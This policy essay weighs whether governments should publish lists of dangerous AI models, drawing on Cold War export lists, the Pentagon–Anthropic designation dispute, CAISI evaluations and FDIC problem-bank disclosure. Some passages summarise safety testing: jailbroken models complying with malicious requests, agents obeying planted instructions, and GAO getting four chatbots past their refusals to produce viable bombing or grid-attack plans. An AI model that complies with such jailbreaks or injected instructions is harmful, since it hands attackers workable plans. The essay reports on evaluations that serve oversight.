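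A government could publish the ability it tests AI models for and the level that counts as dangerous, but keep the individual tasks secret and replace them regularly. Driving examiners similarly tell learners which skills they need but not which route they will drive. Developers could then plan for the rule and argue about it, but would find it harder to prepare for particular tasks. This would not work for a training compute threshold, which has no tasks to hide, so the EU needs its power to designate models individually. That power makes it riskier to try to avoid the label, but also makes the law less predictable for developers who are not trying to.

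Some avoidance would be welcome. As Marsh and Jacobs point out, the New York Fed's researchers noted that a threshold that discourages banks from growing might leave fewer of them too big to fail. If a developer stayed off a list by making its model actually worse at attacking computer networks, the public would be safer. A published capability threshold could encourage this, though the developer might lose sales. The 10 percent cut in training compute has no such benefit, because it removes the presumption but leaves nearly all of the danger.

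## What does a public list tell rival governments?

Foreign intelligence services would study a public list to work out what the officials who compiled it know. An American list might show a rival such as China which AI abilities American officials fear, how well they can measure those abilities, how far American developers have come, and which dangerous models the officials have missed.

### Reading the entries and the gaps

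Rival governments can already tell which abilities American officials fear, because Executive Order 14409 shows that those officials worry about cyberattacks. A list would reveal more if it covered an ability that few people were discussing.

A rival would need its own tests to judge how well American officials measure an ability. Suppose Chinese testers run eight released models through simulated attacks, and five of the eight are on the American list. If those five did best in the Chinese tests, the testers learn roughly where the American threshold is and that the NSA's test ranks models much as theirs does. But if the three unlisted models include the two that were best at attacking industrial equipment, the NSA's test may not include attacks on such equipment.

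If one edition of the list omitted a dangerous model, a rival would learn little, since officials might not have tested the model yet or might have left it off deliberately. Those explanations would be less likely if several editions omitted the same kind of model. A rival planning to attack a power station could then infer which models American officials were underrating.

A list would reveal the most about developers' progress if it named unannounced models. Foreign governments may have no other way to learn, months before a launch, that a company has crossed the American threshold.

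Naming a foreign model could also expose American spying. If Washington listed a model that a Chinese company had kept secret, Chinese investigators would know that someone had talked or broken in. American officials would probably leave such a model off the list to protect their source, so the model's absence would not show Beijing that the secret was safe.

### China's spy chief names two American models

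China also named models publicly in September 2026, when Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a signed article in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of the country's internet regulator. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chen named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber in both Chinese and English. According to Chen, the two models mark the point at which AI makes it much more efficient to find software flaws and write malware, and easier to turn both into weapons. He saw a serious risk to China's critical information infrastructure.

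Chen's article is more a political statement than a technical assessment. In the opening, translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and urges self-reliance. Cyberattacks are the second of the article's six risks, after the threat to political security from hostile groups that can now fabricate rumours cheaply. Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen also did not mention China's own hacking.

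The Chinese government did not need an American list to learn these names. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, and Chinese security companies were talking about it by June. The named models were no longer the latest, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra ten days before the article appeared. Some people in China had also used Anthropic's models. Martin reports that, days earlier, Anthropic had described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to find several unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

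American analysts could learn about as much from Chen's article as Chinese analysts could from a bare list published by Washington. They could see that Beijing worries about automated hacking, but not whether Chinese officials had tested the two models, what score would have worried those officials, or what they thought of any other model. Chen gave two examples and did not claim to be complete, so nobody could infer anything from the missing models. An official American list would probably be presented as complete, so Chinese analysts could also learn from its omissions.

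| What Beijing might want to know | What it can already find out | What a list of names would add |
|---|---|---|
| Which abilities the United States fears | The executive order specifies cyber capabilities | Almost nothing |
| How well the NSA measures them | Other agencies have published some test results, but the NSA's test is classified | Clues to the threshold and to gaps in the test |
| How far American developers have come | Launch announcements, system cards and use of released models | The existence of models that developers have not announced |
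| Which models the NSA has missed | Very little, since no list is public | Every omission, if the list claims to be complete |

Beijing would therefore learn little about released American models from a list of them, though it would learn more about the NSA. Chen may know much more than a minister would publish in a journal, which would make the list even less informative.

### The Pentagon's list and the Soviet ones

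Critics could object that any official list of valuable technology tells foreign spies what to steal. The Pentagon published such a list during the Cold War, the Militarily Critical Technologies List. *The Critical Technologies Approach* (Fogleman and Viator, 1990) traces it to a 1976 task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments. Bucy's group wanted the government to concentrate on controlling manufacturing know-how, because a country that learns to make a product gains more than one that buys it. Congress wrote the idea into law in 1979.

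The list was supposed to cover technologies that the Soviet bloc lacked and that would bring it significant military advances. So in principle, Moscow could learn from each entry where Washington thought Soviet technology was weak.

The Pentagon kept the list secret until November 1984. Officials said that secrecy had made the list less useful and had raised "unjustified fears" among academics and the public about how much it covered (Halloran, 1984, *U.S. Lists Technology Export Curbs*). They still withheld the entries on cryptography and nuclear power, and the military reason for including each item.

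But the Soviets had their own shopping lists. The US Office of the Secretary of Defense's 1985 white paper, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, describes how they worked. Weapon designers in 12 industries asked for specific Western equipment or documents. The powerful Military Industrial Commission turned the requests into lists, set aside money, and assigned the items to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors. The Soviets issued 3,000 to 5,000 new, amended or renewed requirements each year. Some named the company, or even the person, that had the item. One request from the mid-1970s was for technical documents on particular models of IBM's 370 computer. The "shopping lists" mentioned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* are these Soviet lists, not the Pentagon's.

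The white paper's figures come from the late 1970s and early 1980s, before the American list was public, so the list cannot have guided that spying. The figures don't show whether Soviet planners used the list after 1984. The Pentagon wanted stricter export controls, which gave it a reason to emphasize the Soviet threat, but not to exaggerate how well the Soviets already knew what they wanted.

The American list would have been a poor guide to priorities anyway. Fogleman and Viator report that an early version, in 1978, listed 138 technologies in less than three pages. The classified version later grew to more than 700 pages, and the public one had 243. In 1983 a representative of a forum for universities and the Pentagon complained that the list seemed to be "a catalog of all technologies in the country today". A Soviet planner could have learned more about the Pentagon's priorities from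 the short early version than from the long public one.

The Soviets benefited most from technical detail. They already knew that the American F-18 fighter existed, but documents on its radar helped them build a similar one and, by their own estimate, saved them about five years of development. About 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 Western documents they acquired each year were unclassified, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. A government worried about helping a rival build a dangerous AI model should therefore be much more careful with test records and technical explanations than with the model's name.

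The Pentagon's list became useless for its original purpose. GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013) found that the department had cut the programme's funding in 2011, stopped updating the list and then taken the public version off the internet. Export officials thought the list was too broad and out of date, so they asked their own experts instead. The DoD Inspector General (2016) called it ineffective and found that the department was using two other export-control lists in its place. A foreign government that still relied on the list would have seen American priorities from years earlier. A list of AI models could become equally outdated within months.

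### An al-Qaeda message from 1999

Officials can also give an adversary an idea it did not have. On April 15, 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote to its military chief, Muhammad Atif, about biological weapons, saying that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He said the enemy had done so by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them from easily available materials. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes the message, which an American journalist found on one of two computers he had bought in Kabul. The seller claimed the computers had been stolen from Atif's office.

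Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defense secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population.

The message was private, so Zawahiri had no obvious propaganda motive for blaming the Americans. It is good evidence that he believed their warnings had drawn al-Qaeda's attention to these weapons, but weaker evidence that the warnings caused the programme that the two men started the next month. Osama bin Laden had already called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998. The former CIA director George Tenet traced the group's interest to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* suggests that frustration with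 a stalled nuclear programme may have played a part. Al-Qaeda may have wanted some weapon of mass destruction anyway, and American alarm may have steered it toward anthrax.

The programme achieved very little. It began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and the microbiologist whom Zawahiri recruited could not obtain a strain of anthrax that causes disease. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. Al-Qaeda abandoned his successor's laboratory in Kandahar after the American-led invasion the following year. American warnings may have led al-Qaeda to want the weapon, but it still lacked the ability to build one. This history is less reassuring for open-weight models, because a newly interested group could simply download one.

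Zawahiri's message is a poor guide to how China would react, because China's Ministry of State Security already thinks about cyberattacks. It is more relevant to small groups, and perhaps small states, that have not considered what AI could do for them. Zawahiri was struck by the claim that the weapons were easy to make. Officials could avoid saying anything similar about AI, but then they would have trouble warning a small company that attackers no longer need much skill. That warning could get the company to update its software, but it is also the one most likely to interest a new attacker.

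### Would a rival race, harden, copy or negotiate?

A rival could respond to an American list by trying to build equally capable models. Some Chinese companies were already doing this in June 2026, without an official list to prompt them. Shen (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption?*, reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said China could not let the United States be the only country to have it. The company had just unveiled two tools that it said could match Mythos, according to *China's 360 unveils AI cybersecurity tools claimed to rival Anthropic's Mythos* (Chen, 2026). TechNews' *全球 AI 競爭格局重新洗牌？* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese AI had caught up with Mythos in some cybersecurity settings, citing a new model from Zhipu.

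Zhou sells cybersecurity, so he profits if the Chinese government is alarmed. Even so, Anthropic's announcement was enough to start this activity within about two months. An official list confirming that Mythos was dangerous would have added little. A list that included unannounced models might add more if it persuaded Chinese leaders that they were further behind than they had thought.

A rival could also strengthen its defences. *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes Chinese security companies and universities building up defence and offence in response to threats like Mythos. If an American warning led Chinese hospitals to fix their software, criminals would have fewer victims. But the NSA spies on foreign computer networks, so it might see better Chinese defences as a drawback of publishing.

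A list of names would do little to help China copy the American criteria, but a published threshold would help. Chinese regulators could use the threshold to screen their own companies' models within an existing system. Martin notes that AI services open to the Chinese public must pass a security review and register before launch. The day after Chen's article, China's internet regulator released a new version of its AI governance framework, which identifies "loss of control" as a core risk but is not legally binding. However, a Chinese developer or the Chinese army could also use the published threshold as a target to build toward.

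A published threshold could also help the United States and China negotiate, since they cannot agree to limit an ability until they agree how to recognize it, but it would not make either of them want a deal. In the article, Chen called AI an "international public good" and criticized export controls and closed models. Beijing might therefore use an American list mainly as evidence that American companies are hoarding dangerous technology.

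### Could openness reassure Beijing?

Supporters of openness can argue that a government without this information will assume the worst. Chen wrote that "some countries and organizations" can already find software flaws in large numbers and automate complex attacks. If Washington published its list, Beijing would know which models the NSA considered capable of this and how quickly their number was growing.

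Beijing would not learn from a public list what the United States was doing with the models. American officials could use their early access to a covered model to help protect banks or to look for ways into Chinese networks, and the list would be the same in either case. Publishing the framework, which covers who receives the models and when, would do more to ease Chinese concerns than publishing the names, but only if Chinese officials believed that the Americans were following it.

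### The EU's five-month wait

Allies are more likely to believe what Washington publishes, and they have to defend their networks against the same models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, struggled to get access to one of them. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and agreed in principle in June to give ENISA access, but didn't provide it until September. ENISA got access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after OpenAI released it.

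ENISA knew the name "Mythos" throughout those five months, so an official American list would not have ended its wait for access, which Anthropic controlled. The American export controls that took Mythos 5 offline in June may have added to the delay, though neither Anthropic nor the European Commission has said so.

Knowing the model's name let European politicians ask for something specific. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission calling for ENISA to get access to the model. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, which the company declined because of the short notice. The Commission, which could enforce the AI Act's duties from August, has not said whether any of this pressure worked. But the politicians could hardly have demanded access to a model they had never heard of, and allies would be in the same position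 if only the developer and the NSA knew about a dangerous model.

Allies can prepare for some threats without knowing which AI models pose them. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced AI could transform cyberattacks and cyberdefence within months. An organization could respond by updating its software faster. Martin writes that people have since reported record numbers of software flaws, but that cyberattacks had not risen in proportion by mid-September.

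An ally that wants to test its defences against a particular model needs more detail than a public list would normally contain. Anthropic has also released a restricted version called Mythos 5.1, which has different safeguards, and neither the company nor the Commission has said exactly which configuration ENISA received. Washington could privately give an ally the model's name, version and test results without telling Beijing.

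## Can the power to name be used unfairly?

Officials can use the power to name models against a developer without lying. If five models pass a test for a dangerous capability and the government names only one, its statement is accurate, but customers will assume that the other four are safer. Officials can also threaten to name a model while they negotiate with its developer about something else.

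A public label harms a developer quickly, because customers and investors react before anyone has checked whether officials were right. A secret designation avoids this harm, but if officials held one company's model for the full 30 days and its rival's for only two, the first company would not know about the difference.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk shows how officials can use a label in a dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into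 the Pentagon's AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced on social media that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

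The Pentagon produced its justification afterwards, in a four-page memo dated March 2. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) calls the designation the first of its kind against an American company.

The Pentagon relied on two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" them or secretly add unwanted functions. The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the designation under section 3252 in California and the one under the 2018 act in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

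Officials justified both designations by saying they could not rely on Anthropic, the company that supplied Claude. They did not claim that Claude had a dangerous capability, such as being too good at hacking or being able to help someone make a weapon. Hegseth had told Anthropic's executives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". The label also covered the company and all its products, whereas a list of dangerous models would name individual models.

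### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on August 27. The Pentagon had warned in its memo that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

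The government's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied the company notice and a chance to respond. She also found that the designation did not meet the requirements of section 3252.

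Some of the evidence was embarrassing for the Pentagon. Its regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the memo came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told the company by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April, according to news reports that the court cited, the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

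The appeals court applied a different law and upheld the other designation two to one on September 25, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems created a national security risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

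The same court had refused in April to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Judges may therefore be reluctant to second-guess officials who label a company on national security grounds, even when the company has good evidence.

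Lin's ruling in California left the Pentagon free to buy from a supplier that imposes no conditions on lawful military uses, and it could have done so without calling Anthropic a security risk, as Anthropic's lawyer argued on appeal (Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, reasonably argued for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over such uses. A commander might well prefer another supplier for that reason, but the argument gives little support to the security-risk label. It gives even less to Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, which the government's own lawyers conceded had no basis in statute.

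Anthropic told the California court that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with fears or doubts, and that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. These figures come from a party to the lawsuit, and the surge in consumer downloads helped the company. But the customers it described also needed the government's goodwill, which gave them a good reason to leave whether or not they believed the accusation.

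On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In mid-November the case was still open and the September ruling was still in place. Samuel Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

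### Do American testers single out Chinese models?

Officials can also treat companies unequally through what they choose to publish. CAISI, the American testing body, has published critical evaluations of several Chinese models, beginning with DeepSeek's in September 2025. That evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including an open-weight model from OpenAI. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

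These are serious security findings, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presented them alongside commercial ones, reporting that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American models in "performance, cost, security and adoption". Adoption doesn't measure how well a model resists misuse, and a model that performs worse may well be less dangerous. A Chinese developer could reasonably read the announcement as partly an advertisement for its American rivals.

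Later reports were less one-sided. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot AI's model was the most capable from China when it came out in November 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) said that model was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release in June 2026, and called its results on safeguards and security "mixed". CAISI then tested Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI, which also publishes results for American models. An agency intent on disparaging Chinese companies would be unlikely to publish this praise or share its work with a foreign partner.

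CAISI can also say that it tests American models before release. American developers provide those models under confidentiality agreements, whereas anyone can test an open-weight Chinese model without permission. This explains why CAISI publishes nothing about unreleased American models, but not the lack of similar reports on released ones, which CAISI could test as any customer can.

CAISI puts the Chinese models' names in its report titles and uses the American models mainly for comparison. This affected coverage of the Kimi K3 report. The most capable attackers were American, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* led with the Chinese model's shortfall. The American models' safeguards were also switched off, so the scores could not measure how readily each company's public product would help a criminal. CAISI could answer most of the charge of bias by publishing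 a report in the same format on every frontier model, American or Chinese, soon after its release.

### What judges have asked of regulators

The insurer MetLife won the best-known American case against an official label of this kind. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let a council of senior regulators designate companies whose distress could threaten the country's financial stability. Designated companies came under stricter supervision. The council designated MetLife in December 2014, and Judge Rosemary Collyer overturned the decision in March 2016.

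Collyer found that the council had broken its own published guidance, which promised to assess how likely a company was to get into financial trouble. In MetLife's case, the council assumed the company would get into trouble and considered only the consequences. It also assumed that other institutions would suffer serious losses but did not estimate their size, and it refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018, after a change of administration, so no higher court ruled on her reasoning.

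The council's first mistake resembles confusing hazard with risk. Suppose a government said it would name AI models according to the risk they posed, but then tested them with their safeguards off and ignored who could use them. A developer with strong safeguards could make MetLife's argument. Its case would be much weaker if the government had said from the start that its list measured hazard.

The Pentagon keeps a public list of "Chinese military companies", which cannot get certain government contracts and grants. It listed Hesai, a maker of laser sensors for cars, without first showing the company its evidence. In a ruling on August 18, 2026, Judge Garcia wrote for a unanimous panel that the Constitution required the Pentagon to give Hesai notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before the decision became final (*Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of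 Defense*).

The government had argued that advance notice would let companies hide their links to the Chinese state. The court accepted that a specific danger could justify acting before giving notice, but said a general appeal to national security could not. An AI regulator could make a stronger case for skipping notice if a developer was about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, since nobody could take them back.

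Hesai won because the list damaged its reputation and also took away its legal right to compete for government contracts. Lawyers call this the "stigma-plus" test. McNabb (2026) reports in *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation* that the same court had rejected a similar claim by the drone maker DJI four days earlier. DJI had argued only that the listing shut it out of its trade, which is harder to prove.

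If the US government published a list of dangerous AI models that carried no legal penalties, the developers on it might have little constitutional protection, because they would have suffered the stigma without the "plus". The list could still hurt them. In *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a case brought by the drug-services company WuXi AppTec, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compared the Pentagon's list to a scarlet letter and noted that Congress created it partly to warn others away. The judge temporarily blocked WuXi's designation after finding all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient, according to Ropes & Gray (2026).

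### Protections for a named developer

These cases suggest that a fair naming power would need published criteria, notice and written reasons. The judge in MetLife's case could check the council's decision against its own guidance, and published criteria would let a judge do the same in an AI case. Notice gives a developer the chance to correct mistakes, such as the Pentagon's belief that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely. Written reasons make it harder for officials to change their justification later, as the Pentagon did when it stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere in mid-operation and began to emphasize future versions of the model.

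Equal testing matters because a model's results vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose two companies' models each succeed 10 percent of the time, as Kimi K3 did in the simulated network attack, and officials designate any model that succeeds at least once. A model given one attempt has a 10 percent chance of designation, while a model given ten has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Officials could treat models with the same success rate very differently without falsifying any results, so the rules need to fix the number of attempts, the time allowed and the tools each model can use.

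A developer also needs a way to appeal to someone other than the officials who made the decision, and a way to get off the list when the facts change. The table shows how the two main regimes compare with these protections.

| Protection | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes, but the annex gives the Commission wide discretion | Only the general criterion; the threshold is classified |
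| Notice before the decision | Article 52 promises no hearing before an individual designation, but general EU law does | Not required |
| Reasons | General EU law requires them for the developer; the public list need not include them | Officials share assessments "as appropriate" |
| Equal testing | The compute threshold is the same for everyone; individual designations depend on the Commission's judgment | Not required, and developers choose whether to take part |
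| Appeal | EU courts | None in the order |
| Removal | The developer can request reassessment after six months | No procedure |

The EU does much better, but its reassessment procedure is limited. The Commission only has to consider a request, and the request must rest on new reasons. A developer that thinks the Commission was wrong from the start would therefore have to go to court, as Zalando did.

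The American order offers no appeal, but a developer could still sue over its constitutional rights. It could claim retaliation, as Anthropic did, or lack of notice, as Hesai did. The second claim would be difficult because the framework is voluntary, so the government could say that a covered designation takes away no legal right. Even if the developer won, the Hesai ruling entitles it only to unclassified evidence, and the NSA's test is classified. A judge or an independent expert with a security clearance could check the test on the developer's behalf, but the order doesn't provide for this.

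Courts are also slow compared with AI development. MetLife waited about 15 months for its ruling. Anthropic waited more than five months for the California decision, although that court had suspended the designation within weeks. A model could be obsolete by the time its developer won, and the public might remember only the label. A chance to respond before publication would usually help a developer more than a right to sue afterwards. Developers should also not have to ask for removal. Each entry on an official list could have an expiry date, so that officials would have to retest the model or remove it.

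## What could be published, when and to whom?

A government could publish a model's name, the reasons for its decision and the test records. This would give buyers, defenders and critics everything they could use, but thieves and rival states could read it too. Keeping everything secret would withhold the information from all of them. Officials could also release only some of it, delay naming the model, or show the full record only to people who can check the government's work.

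| What officials disclose | Benefit it keeps | Hazard it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria only | Developers can plan, and outsiders can argue about the rule | Singles out no model for thieves or customers | Nobody outside can see if officials apply the rule evenly |
| Totals only | Legislators can see if the programme is growing or stalling | The same, if there are many candidates | Favouritism stays hidden |
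| Names without reasons | Researchers can compare listed and unlisted models | Copiers and rivals get no technical detail | Defenders get no advice, and readers may confuse hazard with risk |
| Names after a fixed delay | Everyone eventually gets the names | Developers have time to improve security | Buyers and defenders learn late |
| Names once officials have verified the protections | The same, but with no certain date | Thieves learn the name only when the model is harder to steal | Officials or the developer can stall |
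| Full findings for legislators and auditors only | Someone outside the agency can catch mistakes and bias | Almost all the hazards of publication | The public has to trust them |

Officials can combine these choices, for example by publishing criteria now, totals every year and names later. Criteria are the easiest to publish, and even governments that distrust each other publish them. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, has an appendix on how to grade AI safety risks, and the EU publishes its training compute threshold. Publishing totals safely is harder than it looks, as American bank regulators discovered.

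### Counting problem banks

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has a public rule for its secret list of problem banks. As FDIC's *Managing the Crisis* (2024) explains, examiners score each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on its capital, assets, management, earnings and liquidity, then give it an overall rating. A bank with an overall 4 or 5 goes on the list. In the mid-1980s the FDIC's chairman, William Seidman, told a Senate committee that the list had 1,196 banks and that more of them were in the West than in the East. He did not release their names, according to Los Angeles Times' *The FDIC has 1,196 banks on its ‘problem list.’*

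From 1990 the FDIC also published the banks' total assets, which revealed more than the agency intended. In the last quarter of 2021, the total rose by about $119 billion even though the number of banks fell. A few small banks could not have caused such a jump, so the public could tell that at least one big bank was probably in trouble. S&P Global (2022) reported that people across the industry wondered which institution was responsible.

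In February 2025, the FDIC stopped publishing the total assets of banks on its Problem Bank List, and it now gives only the number of banks. Its acting chairman, Travis Hill, said that changes in the industry had made it easier to identify a large bank on the list (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). *FDIC Ends Disclosing Total Assets of Banks on "Problem Bank List"* (Richter, 2025) quotes his other reasons: the public might guess the wrong bank and start a run on it, customers might flee a bank that examiners had marked down for something unrelated to its finances, and supervisors might avoid downgrading a large bank that deserved it because they feared the effects of disclosure.

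That last reason should worry anyone designing an AI list, because publication can corrupt the decision about whether to list a model. An official who knows that a designation will be public within days and could hurt a company with powerful allies may find reasons to call the test inconclusive.

Richter, a financial blogger, is unconvinced. The FDIC had published the total for more than 30 years, and Richter argues that fear of disclosure helps keep banks from doing stupid things. He adds that the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank began with losses shown in the bank's own accounts, not with the FDIC's list. AI developers similarly disclose a lot in their system cards, so officials can only partly control what the public works out by keeping a list secret.

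It is hard to identify the listed banks from a count alone because there are so many banks. The list had 47 banks in the second quarter of 2026 (S&P Global, 2026), about 1.1 percent of the 4,238 that FDIC (2026) counted. If officials designated four of twelve frontier models, a model picked at random would have a 33 percent chance of being on the list, and anyone who looked at public test scores could guess much better than that. A monthly count would make guessing even easier, because if it rose from three to four in a month when only one company had finished a frontier model, readers could identify that model. Officials could reduce this problem by publishing the count once a year.

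Secrecy also encourages outsiders to make their own lists. Problem Bank List, a website, describes an unofficial list of banks against which regulators had taken public enforcement actions. It had 148 names and the official list had 123. If the counts date from the same time, at least 25 banks on the unofficial list were not on the official one. Calculated Risk's *Q2 2022 Update* (2022) reports that about 23 percent of the banks that had ever appeared on the unofficial list had failed, compared with the 10 to 12 percent that the media often quote for the official one. The unofficial list was therefore somewhat informative, but the outsiders had public enforcement records to work from. People guessing which models the NSA has designated have only test scores and rumours, and would probably make more mistakes.

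### The auditors who hid which model did what

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) did almost the reverse of the FDIC, by publishing the names but concealing which result was whose. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes secret tests its staff ran that spring on Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most used AI platforms. GAO randomly assigned each platform a letter from A to D and one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people or an attack on the electrical grid. All four platforms' safeguards reacted, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but GAO got around them with common techniques. Each platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours, and GAO checked with experts and by other means that the plans were viable.

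The October report blacks out some details of the plans and uses letters instead of product names in its results, so a would-be attacker cannot tell which product helped with which attack. Users and legislators can still see that four popular products share a weakness, and all four companies have to answer for it. Their replies appear in the appendices.

The letters also prevented an unfair comparison. GAO tried only one scenario on each platform. A headline naming a chatbot that had planned a bombing would therefore have made the two platforms in the grid scenario look safer, even though GAO never asked them for a bombing plan.

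GAO's method worked because all four platforms failed. If one had resisted every attempt, its developer would have shared the blame with the others, and customers who wanted the safest product could not have identified it. A list of dangerous models is supposed to separate models that meet a threshold from those that don't, so officials could rarely use this method for the list itself. They could use it for the evidence behind the list, by naming the models that qualified without saying which one had succeeded at which attack.

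GAO's report is also not a ranking of danger, since GAO chose the platforms for their popularity. It came out about half a year after the tests, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so a user who read the report in October could not assume that ChatGPT still ran the model GAO had tested.

### Waiting for a date or for better security

A fixed delay is easy to understand and hard for officials to abuse. If the law required them to publish each name 90 days after a designation, they could not hide a friendly company's model indefinitely. Ninety days would also have roughly covered the quicker security improvements that Anthropic began in April 2026 and mostly finished by early summer.

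The delay would give defenders less warning. UK AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April. If it had waited 90 days, it would have named the model in July, when Moonshot AI was about to release the weights of Kimi K3, a weaker model that could sometimes complete the same simulated attack. Defenders would have lost nearly all of their three months' warning. Officials could avoid much of this loss by publishing the advice immediately and the name later.

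Alternatively, a government could withhold the name until an inspector confirms that the developer protects the model's weights well enough. This matches the risk of theft better than a fixed date, because some developers need two weeks to secure the weights and others need a year. But a developer that dislikes publicity would have a reason to delay the improvements, while one that wants the prestige of a listing would hurry. Officials could also keep a name secret for years by repeatedly judging the protection inadequate.

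A deadline would solve that problem but could force officials to publish a name while the model was still easy to steal. The deadline could allow extensions, provided that the agency explains each one in writing to a congressional committee and each expires unless renewed. The committee would then know which companies were slow, and officials would have to justify their own delays to it.

### Showing the full record to legislators and auditors

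At present even that committee might know very little. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote that "neither the public nor lawmakers" have any meaningful insight into what the most advanced models can do. The groups are advocates, however, and some members of Congress may have had classified briefings. The groups said voluntary disclosure goes only as far as the companies allow, and asked for binding safety standards and mandatory, independent audits.

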